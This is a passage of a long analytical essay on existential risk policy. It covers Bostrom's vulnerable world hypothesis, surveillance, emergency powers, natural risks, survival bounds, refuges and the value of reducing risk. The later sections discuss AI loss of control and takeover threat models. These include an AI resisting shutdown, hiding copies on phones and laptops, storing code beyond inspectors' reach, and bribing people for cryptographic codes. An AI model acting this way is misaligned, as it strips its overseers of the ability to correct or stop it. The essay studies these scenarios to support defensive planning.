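Bostrom also rejects halting all technological development, which he thinks would be unrealistic and so harmful that it would amount to an existential catastrophe. The remaining option is to close the two gaps in government. States would need to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction before it succeeded, and some global authority would need to bind states that had strong reasons to refuse.

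Bostrom describes one possible form of the policing, which he deliberately gives an Orwellian name, the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. If a single misuse of some technology could kill billions, every country would have to take part, including those whose constitutions protect privacy.

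Such a system would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried once and a single success were enough to cause a catastrophe, the police could miss only about 1 attempt in 76,000 and still have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 8 million people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To meet even that standard, the software could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

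Neither power would do much about hidden dangers in experiments. Bostrom defines these as cases in which even well-coordinated people would decide to go ahead, so a world government could make the same mistake. It might order more checks, but it could not check for a danger nobody had thought of.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before acting. The superpowers lived with an obvious nuclear danger for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, but governments might have only hours or days to respond if a blogger worked out how to misuse a published result. He raises the option of building the system early and leaving most of it switched off.

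### Is mass destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was enabling small groups to do more and more damage. In a 2018 blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in the technology industry believed this of bombs, germs, planes and computers, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

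These observations are stronger evidence against a gradual trend than against Bostrom's worry that a single invention could suddenly make mass destruction easy. Nobody could have learned from a graph of bomb-making costs up to 1933 whether glass and a battery would set off a nuclear explosion. The observations also predate today's AI systems, which may help small groups more than earlier tools did. Even so, anyone who wants extraordinary powers now because destruction is becoming easier ought to be able to measure that trend.

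Hanson also worries about building policy around extreme cases. Some unlikely disasters are reasons for more government, while others, such as a world government that could never be removed, are reasons for less, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom says little about the dangers of stronger government because he considers them well known, but Hanson thinks there may be unfamiliar ones too.

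### Steering invention

Inventors do not pick at random, so the urn may be a poor model. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that researchers could map how technologies depend on one another, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He thinks the map could be useful without being complete, just as a good car mechanic does not need to inspect thousands of parts to find a fault because he knows roughly how they fit together.

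Bostrom partly agrees. He wants societies to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He expects this to do little more than delay the danger, because some weapons may always be easier to develop than any defence against them. A list of dangerous inventions would also help anyone who wanted to build them.

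In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) think that scholars of existential risk give up on bans too easily. Their example is weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses, and they say it seems to have curtailed further research. But many countries still seed clouds to make rain, and the technique was never very effective as a weapon, so governments gave up little. The biologists who abandoned work on mirror bacteria set a better precedent, although those bacteria also had few obvious uses. A ban is much harder to keep when the technology would make someone rich or powerful, and the proposed bans on superintelligence would face this problem.

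### The danger of permanent tyranny

Bostrom concedes that mass surveillance and world government could do terrible harm. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave dissenters nowhere to hide. If a world government came under the control of a bad ideology, no rival country would remain to show that people could live better. Such a tyranny might never end, and would then itself be an existential catastrophe.

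Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a black ball will appear this century, and that surveillance would prevent the resulting disaster 80 per cent of the time. Building the surveillance system would then reduce the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than 4 points, it would do more harm than good, even if tyranny were no worse than the disaster. Tyranny might well be worse, because humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people but not from a regime that never ended. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the disaster or the tyranny is.

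Ćirković fears that surveillance would also create enemies. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Red Guards beat the father of a young astrophysicist, Ye Wenjie, to death. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. This is plausible, but a novel is not evidence for it, and the effect would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of a working system. If surveillance let the police stop 99 per cent of attacks, attempts would have to increase more than a hundredfold before more attacks succeeded than without it.

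Cremer and Kemp question whether surveillance would work, because they find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also point out that the armed forces and technology companies likely to run it are often the ones creating the most dangerous technologies. In a later version of the paper (2024), they warn of a high "response risk", meaning the field could recommend remedies that do more harm than good.

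Critics sometimes overstate the position they are criticizing. Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", but he claims only that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, general protection requires these powers, which is one reason to want them. He leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published in a policy journal, listed policy implications and gave a TED talk on the subject that drew over 2.5 million views, so he can hardly have meant it as an innocent thought experiment. Both points are fair. Bostrom's paper does not recommend the panopticon, but a politician who wanted one could quote the paper without its qualifications.

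Bostrom also defends the idea by arguing that a careful system begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one built in a panic. Its designers could require several independent bodies to give permission before anyone used it. This safeguard might restrain the government that built the system, but it would also have to survive every later government.

### Whose values, and who decides

Cremer and Kemp complain more broadly that a small group with unusual values has shaped the study of existential risk. They call the group's outlook techno-utopian. It combines a strong form of longtermism with transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming more than human, and total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being no matter who enjoys it. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The field's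 main research centres are at a few elite universities and around San Francisco, and very rich donors supply much of the money.

These values affect what counts as a disaster. In other work, Bostrom treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find that absurd. An official who accepted the definition might also see a lasting halt to dangerous research as a catastrophe, though most people would see it as a precaution.

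This objection is weaker against the vulnerable world hypothesis, because people don't need an unusual moral theory to want to prevent a billion deaths. Values matter more in deciding how much freedom to give up to prevent them. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to study and discuss such policies in deliberative assemblies before a wider group of citizens approves them.

Cremer and Kemp expect this to produce better decisions as well as fairer ones. They cite mathematical work and simulations in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than less diverse groups of more able individuals. It is unclear how well that result applies to a technical question that most of the group know nothing about. They also argue that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, showing little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change.

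Whether public approval would restrain exceptional powers depends on how frightened the public is. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to block extreme measures, while Bostrom expects voters who have seen cities destroyed to demand them. The Patriot Act supports Bostrom's view. It greatly expanded American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1.

### Deliberating in time

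Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and the referendum followed more than a year later. A government that had just learned of an easy way to make a deadly germ could not wait that long. It might also be unable to explain the danger to a hundred citizens without spreading the knowledge it wanted to contain.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard scholar who wrote *Thinking in an Emergency*, denies that people must choose between thinking and acting quickly. She told David Johnson in an interview that people can deliberate beforehand and build their conclusions into laws, procedures and drills. Someone who has prepared for a crisis may have to improvise one step but has already rehearsed the other nine. Her examples include Switzerland, where in 2003 about 80 per cent of voters supported keeping the country's fallout shelter system. The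 system required every citizen to build a shelter at home or pay towards a place in a public one.

Scarry also thinks governments exaggerate the need for speed to avoid asking permission. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, supposedly because there may be only minutes to decide. She calls nuclear weapons "monarchical weapons", according to a review by Frykholm, and blames them for the lack of congressional declarations of war since the Second World War. She argues that presidents with that much power see little reason to seek approval for smaller wars. The timing is consistent with her argument, but formal declarations of war also became rare after 1945 among countries without nuclear weapons.

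In *Who Defended the Country*, Scarry uses the attacks of 11 September to test the argument from speed. By her timeline, controllers lost radio contact with American Airlines Flight 77 55 minutes before it hit the Pentagon. (The 9/11 Commission later put the crash eight minutes earlier.) The military, which had long claimed to need only minutes, did not stop it. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by phone what had happened to other planes and, according to Scarry, took a vote before attacking the hijackers. They did this within about half an hour of the hijacking.

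Two flights are little evidence for a defence policy. Charles Knight objected that nobody knew whether the passengers had caused Flight 93 to crash, but the 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the hijackers brought the plane down because the passengers were about to overcome them, which supports Scarry. Paul Kahn replied that the United States would remain vulnerable to many modern threats whether it relied on popular deliberation or on expensive weapons. The passengers also knew what the danger was and could reach the people causing it, which would not be true of people facing an engineered virus.

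Scarry's approach is best suited to familiar kinds of emergency. A legislature can decide years before a pandemic who may close schools and airports, for how long, and who can overrule those decisions. It cannot write detailed rules for a weapon nobody has imagined, but it can still decide in advance who would be in charge and who could remove them.

### Whether emergency powers lapse

Rules made in advance can also specify when special powers end, but governments have a mixed record of giving them up. The Romans first appointed a dictator in 501 BC, did so dozens of times, and abolished the office after Julius Caesar's murder (Azure, 2007). Dictators normally served for no more than six months, and this limit held for centuries until Sulla, and later Caesar, took the office backed by armies.

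In 1973 a Senate committee reported that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933. Congress responded in 1976 with a law under which each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have found renewal easy, and the emergency that President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran was still in force in 2025.

Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and the other two did not lapse until 2020. Gross (2003) quotes a warning that civil liberties face a "downward cycle" as one attack follows another. According to Cremer and Kemp, governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before. Most pandemic restrictions have since ended, however, and the American national emergency over COVID-19 ended in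 April 2023.

Such powers may not even save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. Badly run governments may both rely more on these powers and handle disasters worse, so the powers may not have caused the additional deaths. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentrating authority reliably helps.

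Emergency powers seem most likely to lapse when the emergency has a clear end, as a war or an epidemic usually does. Terrorism has no clear end, and a black ball would not have one either, because people would still know how to use it. Unless someone invented a defence, the surveillance would have to last as long as that knowledge did, so an expiry date, one of the main democratic safeguards on emergency powers, would be no use.

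### Limiting access while a technology is rare

The practical steps Bostrom suggests are far more modest than the panopticon. They include background checks for staff in some laboratories, stricter know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers, and better systems for whistleblowers. Governments could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Legislatures could adopt all this in the usual way, but the rules would burden many innocent people before any attack, which is one mark of an extraordinary measure.

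Limits on access can also achieve more than attempts to change people's motives. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people able to destroy civilization from a million to 10,000 would lower the chance that someone did so from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Such a cut is realistic only while a technique is difficult and confined to a few specialized laboratories. Bostrom thinks that period could last several years for some technologies. If researchers used the time to develop an adequate vaccine or other defence, people would not need to wear freedom tags.

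## Risks that no policy could remedy

People call a danger "beyond remedy" for at least four reasons, and only one of them rules out a remedy altogether. Yet some people conclude that humanity's survival is out of its hands because of dangers like exploding stars, which even a world government that watched everyone could not prevent.

| Why people call it beyond remedy | Example | What people can still do |
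|---|---|---|
| No physical means could prevent it | Empty space collapses into a lower-energy state | Nothing |
| Nobody could undo it once it began | An AI system permanently escapes human control | Stop it from beginning |
| Nobody can foresee it | A side effect of something not yet invented | Prepare for the damage, whatever causes it |
| Only institutions that don't exist could prevent it | An easily made weapon that some countries refuse to control | Create the institutions in time |

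### Dangers that nothing could stop

Vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space, is the clearest case, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light, so no warning could reach us first. A nearby gamma-ray burst, a jet of radiation from a stellar explosion, is a less clear case. Nobody could prevent one, but people with shelter and stored food might survive its main effect on Earth, the destruction of much of the ozone layer. The sun will make Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, though ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that people may have adapted or moved elsewhere by then.

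*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from all natural dangers combined, including undiscovered ones. It applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were about 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be only one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower.

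A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 is almost impossible to believe, because humanity's chance of surviving this long would be only one in a million. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the upper bound, set where the chance of survival is one in ten, to 1 in 870,000 a year, or 1 in 8,700 a century.

Survivors are a biased sample, however. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a second event, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years, while this ability typically took a million years to appear. The few species that acquired it before dying out would nearly all have done so unusually early, and would look back on a history of only about 1,000 years. A 200,000-year history is therefore good evidence of a low risk even among survivors. If the ability appears by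 a single chance step, accounting for the bias always raises the bounds on extinction risk by less than a factor of two.

The reasoning fails if intelligent observers always need nearly 200,000 years to develop, since every surviving species would have a long history, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have varied a great deal. Their bounds also fit the fossil record, in which a typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years.

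The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that an old hazard may do more harm to a fragile modern civilization than it did to scattered bands of hunters. A volcanic eruption that our ancestors survived could now interrupt the trade that feeds billions of people.

Vacuum decay needs separate treatment because it would destroy whole regions of space. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's survival for over four billion years cannot show that such events are rare, because observers exist only in regions that have escaped them.

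For some other cosmic disasters, astronomers can avoid this problem by looking at places whose destruction would not have affected Earth. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and many stars have lasted more than 10 billion years. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, because light from a destroyed region would reach Earth at the same moment as the destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that the average time between such disasters is at least 1.1 billion years.

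The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet's formation date usually reveals nothing about its dangers. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so late-forming planets are as likely as early ones to survive long enough to produce observers. He is right about asteroids and most other hazards, but not about vacuum decay. A vacuum decay bubble that swept through this part of space six billion years ago would have prevented Earth from forming. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version, and they apply their argument from Earth's age only to vacuum decay.

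Estimates suggest that the risks no policy could remedy are tiny. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list estimates of one dangerous supernova every 100 million years and one dangerous gamma-ray burst every 170 million. Adding vacuum decay at its upper bound of one per billion years gives about a 1 in 600,000 chance per century that any of the three will happen. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI this century is about 60,000 times larger. His figure is a personal judgement, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the AI risk would still be about 60 times larger than the other three combined.

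An experiment might also cause vacuum decay, but people could prevent that by not running it. Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from particle accelerators below one in a trillion, since cosmic rays produce similar collisions at least a thousand times as often. Kent replied that on the most cautious assumptions cosmic rays produce them only ten times as often, so the yearly risk could be as high as one in ten billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 0.8 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations. A regulator might reasonably ask for stronger evidence of safety.

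### Disasters that nobody could undo

Many disasters can be prevented but not reversed, which is why Bostrom thought trial and error could not handle them. Loss of control over AI is the most disputed example. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers AI systems operating outside anyone's control and distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible.

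A government can plan for damaging cases in which AI systems run out of control. If this happened by accident, perhaps because thousands of systems were reacting to each other too quickly for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers could disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system deliberately resisted, the authorities would need stronger and stronger measures, from isolating one data centre to shutting down networks and finally electric power. Gruetzemacher would cut the power only if a takeover were imminent, because doing so would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The authorities would also have to find every remaining copy of the AI before restoring service, because a copy hidden on people's phones and laptops could restart once the news reported that the emergency was ending.

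By definition, no response plan could help in the impossible cases, so Gruetzemacher recommends making them rarer by preparing the physical world in advance. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment under human control. Power stations could keep manual shut-off switches that no computer could override. These measures would rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, so people would not need to outwit a superintelligent system. Whether a disaster is irreversible would then depend partly on what people had done beforehand.

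He calls this kind of resilience more politically achievable than slowing AI development. That may be true of shut-off switches at power stations, but a hardware rule for every robot would need wide international agreement. He concedes that many of his measures would do little unless most of the world adopted them. His examples also assume that today's secure systems could withstand a superintelligent attacker, but an AI that couldn't break a code might persuade or bribe someone who knew it.

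### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks lasting control of AI is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeyed literally would stop in the middle of the motorway. One with some common sense would pull onto the shoulder, and one that understood people better would guess that the passenger needed a toilet and drive to a rest stop. The most advanced car would not wait for an order, and might take the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. As the car's judgement improves, the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control and risk foolish or malicious orders, or hand it over and hope for the best, but that neither choice gives them both control and safety.

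AI does pose this dilemma, but so do armies, which are dangerous whether they obey every order or none. Societies deal with the problem imperfectly by limiting what commanders may order, and few people would call armies uncontrollable in principle.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out a stronger argument from Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. The system would also keep changing itself, and could store parts of its code where inspectors couldn't reach them. A single failure might leave no chance to try again.

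Some researchers support this conclusion with Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953. It implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will behave safely. If someone wrote such a checker, an adversary could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program would then do something harmful if the result was "safe" and behave safely if the result was "unsafe", so the checker would be wrong about it in both cases.

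Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but point out that it is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers can restrict themselves to components they have proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve safety. One of their designs filters an AI's outputs, replacing any that break the rules with harmless ones. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wants AI systems to prove that their recommended actions are safe, and observes that even a superintelligence cannot prove something false.

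Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a proof about a fixed system stops applying when the system rewrites itself. He shows that no general method can determine whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Having a second AI supervise the first would not help, since a supervisor capable of the job would need a supervisor too. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing in any way that affects their behaviour. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a similar limit on checking improvements, but also describes how to restore guarantees.

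These theorems rule out only a checker that gives the right answer every time. A cautious checker could still approve a change when it found a proof of safety and reject everything else, including many changes that were in fact safe. The resulting system would be slower and less capable, which a company in a race might not accept. A harder problem is deciding what to prove, because a proof that an AI follows the wrong rule would not protect anyone. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a precise rule separating acceptable outputs from harmful ones, and admit that writing it would be the main difficulty in practice.

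Yampolskiy accepts that people can make AI safer, but says partial safety is not enough when the whole species is at stake. This is the weakest part of his argument. He is right that a small constant risk eventually becomes a large one, since a 0.1 per cent annual chance of losing control would add up to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. But if the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. A safety method that reduced the risk fast enough could therefore keep the total low without guaranteeing safety.

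Other pessimists don't share Yampolskiy's view that the problem of controlling AI is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, as saying that he would feel relaxed about the problem if people had 200 years to solve it and no penalty for failing. The researcher Paul Christiano adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build the machine. Even if Yampolskiy is right, uncontrollable AI differs from an exploding star because people have to build it.

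### Unforeseen dangers and missing institutions

Lawmakers cannot ban an invention that nobody has thought of. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might die out included "something unforeseen", because he thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had imagined every serious danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies nobody has yet developed may be the greatest direct threat of extinction.

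People can recover from a danger they failed to foresee if it develops slowly enough. Manufacturers began selling CFCs around 1930, and more than forty years passed before anyone realized the chemicals threatened the ozone layer. Governments still had time to end production. Preparation can also protect people without a correct forecast, because different causes often do similar damage. An asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight, and a country with enough stored food would be better off after any of them.

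A lack of institutions can be a temporary obstacle. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but eradicating the disease required an international body that could organize vaccination everywhere, and none existed for the next century and a half. Countries founded the World Health Organization in 1948, and smallpox was gone within thirty years.

This example is encouraging only if there is time. People had lived with smallpox for centuries and could wait a few more decades, but they might not have that long with a new weapon. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about AI systems spread across many countries, which no government could shut down alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. If these systems had to be shut down before governments had agreed on how to respond, a later agreement would come too late.

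### The value of reducing a risk that never ends

If serious danger will never go away, as pessimists believe, reducing it in one century might seem hardly worthwhile, since something else would probably destroy humanity later. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out how much the reduction would be worth.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives each century that humanity survives a value *v*, and assumes that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

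*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival gives them this century, worth *v*, and then the same future as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

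*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth lowers it by 2 percentage points and protects a future worth 5*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*. Cutting a 1 per cent risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.1 points, but the future is worth 100*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. In this model, a high risk of extinction does not make preventing it more important, though many people think prevention is then astronomically important. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century.

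The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Some writers believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which it will learn to manage its technology. Let the risk stay at *r* for *N* centuries and then fall permanently to a lower level, *s*. The gain becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first part cannot exceed *fv*. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by that period's value. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk starts at 20 per cent.

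| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

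Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. People who expect humanity to become wiser seldom explain how that would cut the risk a hundredfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of the risk, while most pessimists worry about new technology. He also doubts that countries would spend as much on safety as Aschenbrenner's model recommends, since each would prefer to let others pay. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period.

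These doubts may not be enough to support his conclusion. Someone who gives the most hopeful case in the table only a 1 per cent chance should still value the effort at about 1.7*v*, or 17 times as much as if the risk never fell. If they give it one chance in a million, the value drops to barely more than 0.1*v*. No evidence can settle which probability is right, so claims that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable depend heavily on a guess.

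People alive today have good reason to make the effort in either case. Cutting a risk of extinction from 20 to 18 per cent would save 164 million of them in expectation. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more also still holds, because it is based mostly on the lives of people already born.

### What fatalists get right

In *Straw Dogs* (2002), the British philosopher John Gray argues that humans are no more able than other animals to take charge of their fate. Knowledge accumulates, so each generation is more powerful than the last, but wisdom and decency do not accumulate in the same way. A society that has abolished torture can bring it back. In his view, humanity cannot decide to use its power well because it is not an agent, only billions of people with conflicting needs and illusions. They will use new technologies to kill as well as to heal. Gray sees the belief that they can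 do better as a remnant of Christianity, a hope of salvation that persists without belief in God. Instead of despair, he suggests that people give up trying to remake the world and learn to see it clearly.

The history of arms control fits this account well. American and Russian leaders spent decades negotiating limits on their largest weapons, and their successors let the last of those limits lapse. But some achievements don't depend on each generation staying wise. Smallpox would remain absent from nature even if nobody today were virtuous. Governments also protected the ozone layer without humanity acting as a single agent. Their interests conflicted, but they signed a treaty that made it expensive to stay out.

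Gray's pessimism doesn't make effort pointless, though people often draw that conclusion from views like his. Ancient philosophers called a version of this mistake the Idle Argument, which Cicero describes in *On Fate*. It holds that there is no reason to call a doctor when you are ill, because fate has already settled whether you will recover. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor, so a person who believes the future is fixed may still have to act to bring it about.

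A danger that people can't prevent reduces the value of their efforts against other risks only in proportion to its probability. Suppose humanity faces a 10 per cent risk that it can reduce and a separate 50 per cent risk that it can't. Its chance of surviving both is 45 per cent. Halving the first risk raises that chance to 47.5 per cent, half the improvement it would bring without the second risk. Half the improvement is still large, and the cosmic dangers that people can't prevent are far less likely than 50 per cent.

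Reducing the risk of extinction would be worthwhile even if extinction were eventually certain, just as saving patients' lives is worthwhile although they will all die eventually. In Thorstad's simplest model, humanity is bound to die out because the risk never falls, but cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is still worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century of human existence.

### Food reserves and refuges

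Preparations for surviving a catastrophe, such as food reserves, are useful when prevention fails. An adult can live on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so feeding 8.2 billion people for a year would take roughly 1.8 billion tonnes. At $250 a tonne, that would cost about $450 billion, not including storage. Five years without harvests would require a reserve of about three times the world's annual cereal crop, and buying that much quickly would raise prices enough to starve poor people now. A reserve of several months is more realistic, and Finland has long kept one.

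Such a reserve would allow time to produce food in other ways. Researchers have proposed growing seaweed, turning wood fibre into sugar, and feeding natural gas to edible bacteria, none of which needs a normal growing season. Gruetzemacher says no country has acted on this research. He considers food the easiest place to begin preparing for an AI emergency, because leaders who know their people can eat will be more willing to shut down networks or power when they have to. But factories that turn gas into food need electricity, so a power shutdown would require food already in store.

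Refuges are meant for disasters that kill nearly everyone. A few hundred people in a sealed shelter, with seeds, tools and several years' food, might start again after an engineered pandemic, but only if they are inside before the germ arrives. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "stealth" scenario in which a germ infects most of humanity before anyone shows symptoms. The shelter would therefore need rotating crews so that it was always occupied, with a long quarantine for newcomers. A refuge would do little against a hostile superintelligence that could search for it.

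Purpose-built refuges also help in only a narrow range of disasters. Most catastrophes would leave many survivors outside the refuges, since people live in almost every kind of environment on Earth, and a few would kill everyone, including the people inside. Remote islands already provide some of the same protection. New Zealand produces far more food than its people eat, and it kept COVID-19 from spreading for much of 2020 by closing its border. But it imports most of its fuel and medicines, so storing more of those might protect more people than digging a bunker.

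## Stronger defences against AI misuse or restrictions on AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that societies should prepare for AI misuse by making hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack with any tool, much as stored food helps people whatever ruined the harvest. The alternative is to restrict who may build, release or use the most capable AI systems. By December 2026 there was some evidence to test the two approaches against, most of it about cyberattacks.

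### Thompson's doubt

Thompson calls *AI as Normal Technology*, the work he is questioning, one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he has seen about AI. Much of its history seems right to him. New technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies, and they destroy some jobs while creating others. They often go through a dangerous period before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did. The economic figures in May 2026 also fitted this pattern. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, unemployment was still under 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable.

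Thompson then asks what would follow if the thesis were wrong. Many technologists expect AI systems to become good enough at programming to build better AI systems, which would in turn build better ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60 per cent. Cars changed the world too, Thompson writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The first country to develop self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage over every rival.

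Thompson also worries about AI systems gaining dangerous abilities that their developers didn't expect, particularly in hacking and biology. He says he could understand a plan that treated AI as normal and let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that treated AI as abnormal and imposed "extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market. Because he concludes that AI is abnormal, Kapoor and Narayanan take him to support the second plan, but they supply their own account of what it would involve.

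The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies have to develop products, reorganize work and satisfy regulators. A criminal doesn't have to do any of these things, so Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that slow adoption protects anyone from misuse. Someone could accept their account of jobs and still agree with Thompson about weapons.

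### The case against relying on restriction

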